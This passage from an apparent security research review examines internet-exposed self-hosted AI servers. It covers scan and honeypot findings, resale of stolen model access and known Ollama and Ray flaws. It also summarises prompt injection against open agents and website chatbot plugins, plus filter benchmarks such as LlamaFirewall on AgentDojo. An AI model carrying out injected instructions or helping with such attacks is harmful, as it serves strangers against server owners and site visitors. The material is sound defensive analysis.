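Loopback binding may still have made a difference. MongoDB was growing quickly, and exposure might have risen much more without the change. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how many installations of each version existed, how many were exposed, and how people installed them.

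Redis 3.2, released in 2016, added a different safeguard to the software, which many websites use to store temporary data. Its protected mode refuses outside connections when the owner has set neither a password nor a network address, and explains how to fix the problem.

Even so, Censys found in 2022 that about 39,000 of roughly 350,000 Redis servers on the public internet (11%) still required no password. Most visible Redis servers therefore had some protection, unlike the AI endpoints in the Mysterium scan, but the two percentages aren't comparable because a Redis server can be identified even when it requires a password, while a proxy can hide Ollama completely. Old versions probably account for some of the 39,000. The official Redis Docker image also turns protected mode off so that other containers can connect, much as Ollama's image overrides its loopback default.

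Elasticsearch, a search database, is the closest parallel to Ollama. It has bound to loopback by default since version 2.0 in 2015, but free installations had no login by default until version 8.0 in 2022. For more than six years, a standard free installation had the same two defaults that Ollama has now. LeakIX describes thousands of exposed Elasticsearch servers, data breaches and ransom attacks before version 8.0. Some of the best-known ransom attacks took place after the move to loopback.

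The Elasticsearch case suggests that loopback binding alone leaves many servers exposed, because many people eventually need to reach the server from another machine. The case is less informative about how much the login helped. A useful test would compare versions 7 and 8 by the share of installations that strangers can open without a password. The version 7 release would have to be recent enough that its owners were still maintaining it.

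Any new default also takes time to spread. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports 2026 Censys figures showing that the oldest software versions on the wider internet barely declined over nine months. Open Ollama servers seem to run newer software, but a server that nobody updates will keep its original defaults until someone switches it off.

### What a scan cannot show

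A scan usually can't identify who runs a server. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* points out that a rented machine running Llama looks the same from outside whether it is a student's project or a company's system for processing customer data. LeakIX says that the servers it found "aren't hobbyist setups on home networks", but the four hosting companies it names account for only a third of those servers, and hobbyists rent cloud machines too. SentinelLABS classified 32% of its hosts as belonging to telecom and residential networks and couldn't classify another 16%.

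Scans also show little about what a server is connected to. SentinelLABS found that over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which it considers the most serious risk in its data. But advertising tool calling means only that an installed model can write requests for tools, and many of these servers may have no application to carry them out.

Testing whether a stranger can use the model is easier, but it means using someone else's computer without permission. Censys sent two harmless questions, including "What is your purpose?", to every model on the 10,600 hosts in its scan. About 1,500 hosts (14%) answered at least one. The share that would work may be higher, because some of the other hosts may have been too slow to answer in time. In a sample of 254 servers in the European Union, between 8% and 12% had a model loaded in memory at any given time, which suggests recent use, though the user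 could have been the owner or an intruder.

Rapid7 came closest to measuring abuse by reading the servers' lists of installed models. Outsiders who create or download a model leave an entry there, and KIberblick reports that 4,209 of the 7,675 open servers, or 55%, had entries that pointed to outsiders. A server could have several kinds:

| Trace in the model list | Servers |
|---|---|
| Marker names, such as ones containing "beacon" | 3,091 |
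| A model downloaded from a bare IP address | 1,817 |
| A model from a free tunnel or throwaway library | 1,721 |
| Models named after GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus together | 1,190 |
| Encoded paths to sensitive files | 55 |

The marker names are good evidence that an outsider had tested whether the server would accept commands. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November, so the owners had probably not looked at their model lists for months. However, a security researcher could leave the same marker as a criminal, and a marker does no harm by itself. The models named after GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were presumably small models with false names, since OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the real weights. The list doesn't record who renamed them or why.

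The file paths on 55 servers come closer to showing an attack, because they pointed to password files, cloud settings and, on ten servers, Ollama's private key. Rapid7 couldn't tell whether anyone had obtained those files. It also didn't know which versions of Ollama the servers ran, so it couldn't say whether they were vulnerable to a known flaw that can be exploited with similar paths.

The true rate of abuse could be higher or lower than 55%. Some of the entries may be harmless, and anyone who can add a model can also delete it, which leaves a clean list. Someone who only sends prompts to an existing model adds nothing to the list, so the method misses the simplest way to steal computing time. The owner may not be able to detect this either, unless a proxy in front of Ollama keeps logs.

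## What attackers do with exposed servers

Honeypots also record prompts, which don't appear in Ollama's model list. Because honeypots have no legitimate users, all their traffic is uninvited, but not all of it is criminal, since search engines and academic researchers contact them too.

### Four fake Ollama servers

Elzer and colleagues kept four decoys online from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two on rented cloud machines in Frankfurt and two on a university network. All four accepted requests on Ollama's default port without a password, and none ran a model. Two simple decoys gave every visitor the same fixed answers. The other two kept track of each visitor until 30 minutes passed without a request, so a model the visitor "downloaded" would appear in the list of available models. They could also do basic sums and repeat words on request. All four imitated Ollama's delays, so a simulated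 download of a model with 8 billion parameters took about eight and a half minutes.

In 84 days the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. The table groups them by what a text filter could have examined:

| Request | Interactions | Share | What a filter could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model list, version or similar information | 230,841 | 79.4% | Nothing |
| Downloading, creating, uploading or deleting models | 3,983 | 1.4% | Nothing |
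| Sums, greetings and other simple prompts | 51,758 | 17.8% | Mostly harmless text |
| Questions about the system, its instructions or earlier messages | 4,286 | 1.5% | Some attempts to extract information |
| Requests for harmful content | 19 | Under 0.01% | Harmful text |

These shares depend heavily on a few persistent visitors. A typical address sent a decoy two or three requests, but one address sent 63,690 to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the total.

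Almost all the attempts to change models were downloads, and they came from only 45 addresses. More than half gave made-up model names, apparently to test whether the server would carry out the command. Another 501 requested abliterated models, which no longer refuse harmful requests. Some visitors tried to create models. One planted a message asking the owner for a bitcoin donation, and others included code to mine cryptocurrency. In 29 cases they gave the new model the name of an official one, which Elzer and colleagues interpret as either a test of access or an attempt to deceive users. Such attempts may explain some of the falsely named models that Rapid7 found on real servers.

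Most prompts had answers that a program could easily check, such as "What is 7 multiplied by 8?", so the visitors were probably testing whether a working model was there. Visitors asked for harmful content, such as a recipe for an illegal drug, in only 19 prompts.

That number is probably too low. The simple decoys could not multiply 7 by 8, so a visitor who checked the answer would have known something was wrong and might have left before sending the request they cared about. The study contains some evidence that a convincing decoy records more requests. The two responsive decoys received 95% of the download requests, although a similar number of addresses tried to download models from the simple ones. But a few persistent visitors could have caused much of that difference.

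Running a real model would make a decoy more convincing but also more dangerous. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes the trade-off in Zenity Labs' own decoy network: attackers can use a permissive decoy to harm other people, but researchers learn very little from an obviously fake one.

### From scanning to resale

Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy, InferD, also worked without running a model. It imitated 14 services on one machine for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first requests arrived within hours. InferD recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and 71% of those addresses sent only one request.

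The most serious attacks targeted the imitation of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many model providers and often stores the owner's keys for all of them. Three addresses sent 601 requests containing a program that would have searched the machine for passwords and cloud credentials. A larger version of the program appeared three days after the first, so someone was still developing it. It would have returned the stolen keys in an ordinary reply, so a firewall that checks for suspicious outgoing connections would not have detected the theft. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports attacks on decoys through the same LiteLLM feature, this time to install a cryptocurrency miner.

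Hammouchi and Lenzini also prepared fake keys to see whether thieves would use them, and nobody did. This is weak evidence about real thieves, because the researchers hadn't placed the keys anywhere thieves were likely to look. A capable attacker could also have recognised the decoy, since it answered in milliseconds and couldn't reason.

Totals from security companies need even more care. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* counts 91,403 "attack sessions" on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of them (88%) in eleven days, using harmless test questions such as how many states there are in the United States. The aim was apparently to find misconfigured gateways that would give free access to commercial models. GreyNoise attributes this campaign to a professional attacker because both addresses had long been used to exploit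 other software. It thinks security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably behind a second campaign, which tried to make servers contact outside addresses.

One of the two addresses, with 30,514 sessions, also appears in the longer version of Pillar Security's report on Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Pillar Security attributes it to the group that tests stolen access before a marketplace sells it. The company recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days, from this operation and others. The two companies therefore saw some of the same activity from different decoys, and adding their totals would exaggerate the number of attackers.

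According to Pillar Security, the operation tests a server two to eight hours after scanners find it. The marketplace then advertises access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price. Shared network addresses connect the testing to the marketplace. The report doesn't trace a paying customer's request to a victim's server, so the size of the trade is unknown.

Pillar Security sells AI security products, but operators can follow its main recommendation, to require authentication, without buying anything. The password or key has to be secret, because the testers also try placeholder keys that developers forget to replace. The company also advises operators to make their servers "less attractive than the next target", which may only move the abuse to other operators' servers.

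### Three flaws and what would have stopped them

**ShadowRay.** Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work across many machines. It runs programs submitted over the network, and the submission interface did not require authentication. From September 2023 to March 2024, attackers used that interface to take over servers in education, biopharma and other sectors, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* found that they had compromised thousands of servers.

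Ray's developers disputed that this was a flaw, since they intended Ray only for strictly controlled networks. They did not issue an immediate fix, and because of the dispute, many security scanners did not warn about the problem. Authentication or a firewall would have kept the attackers out, but a text filter would have had no prompt to examine, because the attackers submitted programs directly.

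Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* describes a second campaign that used the same opening in November 2025. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed, according to the researchers in eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*. This figure counts the servers attackers could reach, and the number they compromised may be much smaller. Seven months earlier, Hou and colleagues had found only 365 matches for Ray Serve, the part of Ray that serves models, so the total depends greatly on what researchers search for.

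**CVE-2024-37032** is a flaw in how Ollama downloads models. Ollama did not check some of the information it received from the model library, so a malicious library could overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* explains that an attacker could then run code, especially in Docker, where Ollama has full administrative rights inside its container.

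Ollama's developers fixed the flaw in 2024. LeakIX probably meant this flaw when it estimated that about 1,000 open servers were still vulnerable. Authentication would have prevented strangers from triggering the download, but only the update also protected an owner who chose a malicious library by mistake.

Ollama versions up to 0.18.1 have a separate flaw that lets strangers make the server contact other addresses. No update had fixed it when Zenity Labs described it, so the remedies were to block strangers and restrict outgoing connections. Zenity Labs' decoys recorded a few dozen attempts to exploit the flaw, from three addresses, in March and April 2026.

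**CVE-2026-7482** is a memory flaw in Ollama versions before 0.17.1. A stranger could use a specially made model file to read other people's conversations, the model's standing instructions and secret keys. Cyera, which discovered the flaw, puts the number of exposed servers at about 300,000 in its advisory *Bleeding Llama* (2026), and The Hacker News gives a similar figure in *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026).

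Neither figure is a count of victims, and both are far higher than the 8,000 to 25,000 Ollama servers that the scans suggest are open at any one time.

The update fixes the flaw, and authentication would have kept out strangers. A password alone would not stop an employee from exploiting the flaw, but a proxy that passes on only chat requests would, because the attack depends on the commands for managing models. An input filter would not detect the attack, because it involves no suspicious prompt. Cyera also advises owners of exposed servers to replace their keys, because a stolen key can still work after the software is updated.

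### When attackers need the model's answers

Some attackers want to use the model itself, and their requests contain text that a filter could recognise. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three people or groups who connected hacking software to its decoys between March and May 2026, trying to use them as free models. One aimed an automated tool at a real French auction site, but the decoy blocked the attempt. Repeated commands to retry suggested that a person was directing the tool. Another sent definitions of 150 hacking tools but no target. The third used a coding agent with instructions that discouraged refusals, and got in with a placeholder key that Zenity Labs had deliberately left working.

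*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a case in which someone used an open Ollama server to make the decisions for an automated hacking tool. The first session began on 12 June 2026 and lasted about eight and a half hours, during which the tool's developer kept adding features. The tool used the server again two days later. All its targets were on private practice networks, so Clark leaves open whether it had a legitimate purpose, though using the server was theft.

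Elzer and colleagues saw no one use their decoys to attack other people. The difference may be due to chance, or it may be because their decoys couldn't produce the answers a hacking tool needs.

In these cases the software sent its full instructions with every request, because the server kept no memory of earlier ones, so a filter could have examined the purpose of the whole operation. It might still have let the requests through, since two of the tools described their work as authorised security testing and real security teams send similar prompts. No one tested a filter on these requests. Clark also points out that the owner of a server like this is not watching it. An owner who doesn't know the server is open is unlikely to have installed a filter for strangers' prompts.

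Prompt injection is another attack that arrives as text. Wiz found that attackers had sent instructions to openly accessible agents, trying to make them run commands on their host. Some installed cryptocurrency miners on the decoys. A filter might have stopped them, but so might requiring a login or denying the agents permission to run commands. Wiz recorded the commands but not the prompts that caused them, so nobody can measure how many of those prompts a filter would have caught.

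### Matching the attacks to the remedies

The table assumes that each remedy works as intended and that authentication covers every request:

| Attack | Authentication | Software update | Text filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing servers for resale | Stops it | No effect | Sees harmless questions |
| ShadowRay | Stops it | No immediate fix | Sees nothing |
| CVE-2024-37032 | Stops strangers | Stops it | Sees nothing |
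| CVE-2026-7482 | Stops strangers | Stops it | Sees nothing |
| Hacking tools on a stolen model | Stops strangers | No effect | Might flag the prompts |
| Prompt injection into an open agent | Stops strangers | No effect | Might flag the prompts |

Authentication is the only remedy that would have helped in every row, but it can fail too. Wiz found that part of LiteLLM accepted invalid login tokens and gave the caller full access, and then saw attackers exploit the flaw on its decoys. A firewall would have kept strangers out even while the login was broken.

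A filter can also introduce a vulnerability. In April 2026, LiteLLM's custom filter feature turned out to have a flaw that let attackers run code on the gateway. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attempts to exploit it began within five days of the announcement, followed by nearly 600 attack requests over six weeks.

In the study by Elzer and colleagues, about 81% of interactions never reached the pretend model, so a text filter would have had nothing to examine. This figure overstates the case against filters, because most of those interactions were harmless requests for information. Excluding these requests, 93% of interactions were prompts. Most of the prompts were sums and greetings, which a well-designed filter would rightly have allowed. Requiring a login would have blocked all the prompts, including the 19 that requested harmful content.

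The figure of 19 in 290,887 may not be the true rate of harmful requests, because decoys attract automated scanners, while people who want harmful text look for a working model. The hacking tools that Zenity Labs and Clark recorded show that text-based abuse of open servers does happen. However, those users were also strangers, so authentication would have stopped them before their prompts reached a filter.

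The objection is stronger for servers that already have a login. These studies can't record an employee jailbreaking the company's model, because the decoys have no employees. They also can't record a customer's email misleading the wholesaler's agent. Elzer and colleagues recorded no instructions hidden in outside documents, but their decoys didn't read outside documents, so that result doesn't show how common such attacks are. Once a login keeps strangers out, these may be the main kinds of abuse left, and a filter could prevent a much larger share of them than the decoy figures suggest.

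None of these teams directly measured how much a password helps. They could do so by putting identical decoys online, half of them behind a login, and comparing how many attacks get past the first request. If they also tracked whether visitors turned away by one decoy went on to attack another, they could see how much of the abuse had only moved.

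## Do developers use secure examples, checklists and filters?

No one appears to have published a trial that gave people either a safe or an unsafe example for deploying a language model and compared the servers they set up. Nor does anyone seem to have tested whether a checklist changes what operators do. The closest experiments involve ordinary software. Surveys and counts of open-source projects give some idea of adoption, but they don't show how many self-hosted servers run an add-on filter.

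### Experiments with ordinary software

In *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), Acar and colleagues surveyed 295 Android developers. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) reports that most of them used search engines and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to deal with security issues. Acar and colleagues then asked 54 students and professional developers to write security-related code under time pressure. Some could use only Stack Overflow, some only Android's official documentation, some only books, and the rest anything they liked.

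*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer et al., 2017) describes a study by Acar and colleagues in which participants who relied on Stack Overflow wrote the code that worked most often but was least secure. Those with the official documentation wrote more secure code that worked less often. Acar and colleagues also checked the 139 Stack Overflow discussions that participants had opened, and only 17% contained secure code.

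The experiment suggests that where people find an example affects how secure their software is, and that they will pass over safe instructions that are harder to get working. But official documentation may not have the same advantage for Ollama, because Ollama's own Docker example opens the port to every network.

Fischer and colleagues searched 1.3 million Android apps for code copied from Stack Overflow. They found it in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those, or roughly 196,000 apps, had at least one insecure snippet, according to *Sorry for bugging you so much* (2025), a later study of how developers handle privacy. Some of the snippets may be in parts of an app that never run, so not all of these apps were necessarily open to attack.

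In a 2019 follow-up, Fischer and colleagues found that more than 99% of the insecure encryption examples on Stack Overflow had a similar secure alternative there. They built a modified version of the site that warned about insecure code and pointed to the safer examples, which significantly helped participants choose secure code. A warning beside Ollama's `0.0.0.0` example would work similarly, by reaching people as they copy the example.

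In 2017, Naiakshina and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to build a website's registration system, and told only half of them to store the passwords securely. None of the other ten did so, even though some used a programming framework with built-in support for it. Students often said they would have stored the passwords securely if they had been working for a company, so the researchers hired freelance developers for a similar task. The freelancers also neglected secure storage unless someone asked for it.

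These results are discouraging for optional protections such as vLLM's API key. They are more encouraging for checklists, since a direct request changed what some participants did. But that request was part of their assignment, and a hobbyist can start Ollama without reading a checklist.

Lack of knowledge is only part of the problem. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* describes Xie and colleagues' interviews with 15 developers, most of whom knew a reasonable amount about security but didn't consider it their responsibility. According to *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fahl and colleagues found that some developers had turned off encryption checks while testing an app and forgotten to turn them back on. Someone who opens a model server to every network for a test could easily forget to restrict it again.

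Many people now ask an AI assistant for setup instructions instead of searching for an example. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 on programming questions that contained insecure code but didn't mention security. The models warned about only 12.6% to 40% of the vulnerabilities, depending on the model and the set of questions. These rates are out of date because much stronger models have replaced all three. Researchers could repeat the test by asking current assistants how to reach Ollama from another computer and counting the answers that include a password or a warning.

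### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The most extensive field evidence on security checklists comes from Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme that covers firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and software updates. An organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies the answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent technical testing. The scheme doesn't cover prompt injection or harmful output, but its firewall, access and update requirements resemble the checklist items that would have kept strangers off the wholesaler's server.

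Organisations with Cyber Essentials certification made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same policy, according to the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) by DSIT, Britain's technology ministry. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives a more recent figure of 92%, which came from the company that provides the free insurance that comes with certification. When DSIT published its evaluation, the UK government cited the 92% figure and said "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security.

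The figures don't prove this, because careful firms are more likely both to seek certification and to avoid incidents. Suppose that certification has no effect at all. Each year, 1% of careful firms and 9% of careless firms make a claim:

| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Firms that claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 95% | 5% | 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 9% = 1.4% |
| Uncertified | 25% | 75% | 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 9% = 7.0% |

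Under these assumptions, the certified firms make 80% fewer claims even though the certificate has no effect. The assumptions are fairly extreme, so the controls probably account for some of the real difference, but the claims data can't show how much.

DSIT's evaluation gives reasons to take this problem seriously. The researchers surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place anyway. DSIT suggests that they may already have been more inclined towards security, or may have been overconfident. Overconfidence is plausible because uncertified organisations were about as confident in their understanding of security as certificate holders were. In follow-up interviews, however, some certificate holders said the process had revealed weaknesses they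 hadn't known about.

DSIT's survey gives little support to the government's further claim that organisations experience fewer incidents involving suppliers when they require those suppliers to be certified. Only 8% of certificate holders had noticed such a reduction since using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57% said it was too difficult to judge.

The evaluation also cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, who found that the controls dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities they examined. Without the controls, none were dealt with. The study avoids the selection problem because it compares the same vulnerabilities with and without the controls. However, it assumes the controls are in place and working, and it counts vulnerabilities rather than attacks.

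In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan reported a similar pattern after matching clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Clients who hardened their systems, by applying secure baseline settings and removing features they didn't need, were almost six times less likely to have a cyber incident. This comparison has the same weakness, because firms that harden their systems probably take other precautions too.

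Controls can also look harmful when the organisations that use them differ from those that don't. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 90% of large businesses required two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), compared with 43% of businesses with fewer than ten employees. But 69% of the large businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 42% of the smallest. Large businesses probably attract more attacks and notice more of them.

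Claims are also a poor measure of the abuse that self-hosters face. In the same survey, businesses reported a median cost of £0 for their most disruptive breach. An owner who loses a few hours of computing time to a stranger may never notice, and is unlikely to file a claim.

Government contracts could provide a better test. In DSIT's evaluation, 35% of certificate holders said they first got certified mainly because a contract required it. Since these firms didn't volunteer out of concern for security, comparing their claims before and after certification with those of similar firms over the same period would remove much of the selection problem.

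### Having a policy and having a setting in force

Relatively few businesses use official checklists. DSIT surveyed 2,112 British businesses between August and December 2025, and 44% had looked for outside information or guidance on cyber security. Only 1% named the NCSC as a source, while 27% mentioned an outside consultant or IT provider. 17% recognised Cyber Essentials when interviewers named it.

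Only 5% of businesses said they held Cyber Essentials, but 24% reported having controls in all five areas it covers. Even if every certified business was among that 24%, most businesses with the controls had put them in place without getting the certificate. Counting certificates underestimates how many firms follow the advice, but it also overstates the scheme's influence if some certified firms would have followed the advice anyway.

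DSIT also found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, and another 10% were adopting them or actively considering it. Of these two groups together, 24% had security practices for AI, 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to. That means about 7% of all British businesses had such practices.

The survey doesn't separate firms that run their own models from firms whose staff use ChatGPT, though the two groups' security practices may have little in common. In the second group, a security practice could be just a rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot.

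DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) found that, of 239 businesses using AI in early 2024, 40% said they had specific security practices for it, 47% said they didn't, and 13% were unsure. The lower figure of 24% in the later survey doesn't show that practices declined, because the 2024 sample had a disproportionate number of medium and large firms and the later figure includes firms that were only considering AI.

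In 2024, the interviewers asked the 150 businesses that had or planned such practices to describe them, and 29% couldn't. Another 27% mentioned "firewalls for AI", and 7% mentioned logins or passwords. A "firewall for AI" could be an ordinary network firewall or a filter that checks prompts, so this answer can't be used to estimate how many firms had filters.

When businesses were asked what security features they expected AI companies to build into their products, 39% said none in particular and 33% were unsure. Toolmakers may therefore feel little pressure from customers to improve their defaults. Even customers who ask for a feature may buy the product without it. One medium-sized business told DSIT's 2025 interviewers that it had pointed out that a customer database lacked two-factor authentication but bought it anyway.

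An organisation can have a security policy without applying the settings it describes. The survey shows that 34% of businesses had a policy to apply security updates within 14 days, but not how many met that deadline. Some people DSIT interviewed assumed that their organisation's data was encrypted but weren't sure.

Certification to a broader standard also leaves this uncertainty. DSIT's evaluation included 53 organisations that were certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. Both surveys relied on self-reports. Independent testing is a better way to check whether a setting is in force, but only 2% of businesses reported holding Cyber Essentials Plus, which requires such testing.

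### What open-source applications include

Source code is more direct evidence, because researchers can inspect it without relying on anyone's memory. *Rising Fast, Prone to Risk* (Gomez-Rangel, Vazquez and colleagues) examined 89 popular open-source applications built around language models. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) recorded what developers document about 30 deployed agents, many of them commercial products.

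| Source | What it counts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez-Rangel and colleagues | Applications with access control | Not given | Under 25% |
| Gomez-Rangel and colleagues | Applications that can run local models but have no access control | 20 of 54 | 37% |
| Dai and colleagues | Agents with approval or authorisation controls | At least 143 of 157 | 91% |
| Dai and colleagues | Agents with sandboxing or similar isolation | At least 107 of 157 | 68% |
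| Dai and colleagues | Agents with tests for prompt injection or similar attacks | 8 of 157 | 5% |
| *The 2025 AI Agent Index* | Agents with no documented guardrails | 9 of 30 | 30% |

The figures "under 25%" and 91% differ mostly because the two studies count different things. Dai and colleagues count an agent that asks its owner before running a command, which limits what the agent can do but doesn't necessarily keep strangers out. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues look mainly at logins and user permissions, but even they list the user's own API key for a model provider as the most common form of authentication, found in 22 applications. The provider, such as OpenAI, uses that key to identify whom to bill for the request, but the key doesn't stop a stranger from opening the application.

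Gomez-Rangel and colleagues put the share of applications that disclose data collection at 27% in one place and 15% in another, so their percentages are best treated as approximate.

Leaving out logins is partly a reasonable design choice. All 89 applications support use by one person, and someone running a model on a laptop may not need a password. It becomes risky when that person moves the application to a shared server, which is easy with the Docker packaging that 22 of the applications provide. Two of the 20 local-model applications without access control also support several users.

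Gomez-Rangel and colleagues also found a bad example in an application for sharing a ChatGPT account. Its configuration template set the database password to "password", so everyone who copied the template unchanged would have the same password.

Dai and colleagues recorded whether a safeguard was present in the code, and they caution that this doesn't show it works. Safeguards may also cover only some of the ways an agent can act. In 123 projects (78%), the researchers identified actions that might be checked when a person is using the agent but could also be reached another way, such as through an automatic mode. They say these cases need review and are not confirmed flaws. Developers could test whether their safeguards work, but only eight projects had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks, compared with 137 that had conventional software tests.

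None of these counts measures adoption of add-on filters. Dai and colleagues sort safeguards into six groups, such as sandboxing and permission rules, but have no group for text classifiers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* uses "guardrails" to cover more than filters, so the 21 agents with documented guardrails may not all have filters. It found that consumer products usually have guardrails built in, while platforms for building agents leave them to the customer. Seven of the 13 business products offered optional guardrails for the customer to set up. Given the results of the experiments by Naiakshina and colleagues, most customers probably don't turn on every optional protection.

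### When the supplier decides

People who add a chatbot to a website often make few of the security decisions. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 ready-made chatbot plugins on more than 10,000 websites. These sites send visitors' questions to commercial models, so most of their owners aren't self-hosters, but they depend on a supplier's code much as self-hosters do.

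Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 sites, didn't check whether a visitor had altered the record of the conversation, so an attacker could add false messages that the model would treat as coming from the site's owner or the chatbot. Fifteen plugins could collect text from the site but didn't separate the owner's content from customer reviews and comments, where a stranger could hide instructions. Of 100 randomly chosen shopping sites, 36 displayed customer reviews or comments on their product pages. Kaya and colleagues questioned the chatbots on those 36 sites, and 13 of them gave details from the reviews.

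The suppliers' choices had a large effect on how often attacks succeeded. In controlled tests, injected instructions got the chatbot to do unauthorised work, such as writing computer code, in 25 to 100% of cases when a plugin failed to keep trusted and untrusted text separate, compared with 0 to 25% when it kept them separate. This is among the most direct evidence that safer code from a supplier can reduce abuse, although the tests did not measure attacks on real customers.

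Many site owners probably wouldn't fix such a problem themselves. Kaya and colleagues checked 200 of the sites by hand and found 37 with a visible chatbot that didn't work, often because the owner's OpenAI account had reached its spending limit. An owner who hasn't noticed that the chatbot is broken probably isn't reviewing its security settings.

After the researchers reported the problems, the supplier of the most widely used plugin fixed the flaw that allowed false messages. That plugin was on about half of the 8,000 affected sites. Its supplier handles the chatbot's requests on its own servers, so it could probably protect those sites without their owners doing anything. The second most popular plugin runs on each customer's website. Its developers made it log a warning when someone attempts the attack, but the plugin remained vulnerable.

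## Benchmark tests of filters

Researchers know much more about how accurate filters are than about how many people install them, because anyone who downloads a filter can test it on labelled texts. Most published results come from static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of attacks and harmless texts. Filters probably do better on these benchmarks than they would against a determined person, who can study a blocked attempt and try again.

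### LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents on 97 everyday tasks, such as answering emails or booking travel, with an attacker's instruction hidden in the content the agent reads. After each run, a program checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's instruction. Many developers use the benchmark, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* page lists results for 29 models.

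Meta tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo with ten language models. Attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without the filters and 1.7% of the time with them, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cybersecurity for Agents*. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports that Prompt Guard 2 alone cut the rate to 7.5%, AlignmentCheck alone to 2.9%, and the two together to 1.75%, a 90% reduction. CodeShield looks for insecure code, so Meta tested it separately.

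AlignmentCheck accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. If the two filters had made independent mistakes, the attack success rate with both would have been about 1.2% (17.6% × 7.5/17.6 × 2.9/17.6). The actual rate was higher, which suggests that they tended to miss the same attacks. Even so, adding Prompt Guard stopped about 40% of the attacks that succeeded against AlignmentCheck alone, and Prompt Guard needs far less computing power. AlignmentCheck used Llama 4 Maverick, a large model that few self-hosters could run.

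The filters also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed from 47.7% to 42.7% (Vaughan, 2026, *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*), a loss of about one in ten of the tasks they would otherwise have finished. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the wholesaler's agent handles 10,000 emails, ten of which contain an injection. At the attack success rates measured on AgentDojo, the filters would reduce the expected number of successful attacks from about 1.8 to 0.2. If the loss of five percentage points also applied to harmless emails, the agent would complete 500 fewer tasks, or more than 300 for each attack prevented. The real loss on harmless emails may be smaller, because some of the measured loss may come from filters dropping poisoned pages that also contained information the task needed.

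With Prompt Guard 2 alone, *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports an attack success rate of 3.3%, while The Daily Pac reports 7.5%. The lower figure follows from the model card, where Meta measured how many attacks each filter prevented when the operator accepted a 3% reduction in completed tasks. Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2%, which reduces the original rate to 17.6% × (1 − 0.812) = 3.3%. The 7.5% figure probably comes from a higher threshold, which causes fewer false alarms. If so, lowering the threshold brings this small classifier close to AlignmentCheck's result.

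At the same 3% reduction in utility, the smaller 22M version of Prompt Guard 2 prevented 78.4% of attacks. A filter from the security company ProtectAI prevented 22.2%, and one from the software company Deepset prevented 13.5%. Meta, which makes Prompt Guard 2, ran the comparison and chose the benchmark.

Meta published the LlamaFirewall results in April 2025, so all ten models are old by current standards. Newer agents may resist more injections without any filter, leaving fewer attacks for filters to prevent.

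Meta also tested its filters on private data. Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of English jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 1%, and AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.5%. Developers are less likely to have trained on test data that is kept private, but outsiders can't check its labels.

Meta's private test also shows that a filter can have a high AUC, a common summary score, and still miss most attacks at a low false positive rate. AUC is the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. The first version of Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, because it gave a few harmless texts very high scores. Prompt Guard 2 has an only slightly higher AUC of 0.998, but it catches more than four times as many attacks at that rate.

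### What AgentDojo's scores miss

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) put a simple filter between agents and their tools, which reduced attack success to zero or the lowest possible level on AgentDojo and three other public benchmarks. They took this partly as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy, and they found weak attacks, software bugs and faulty measures of success in the benchmarks.

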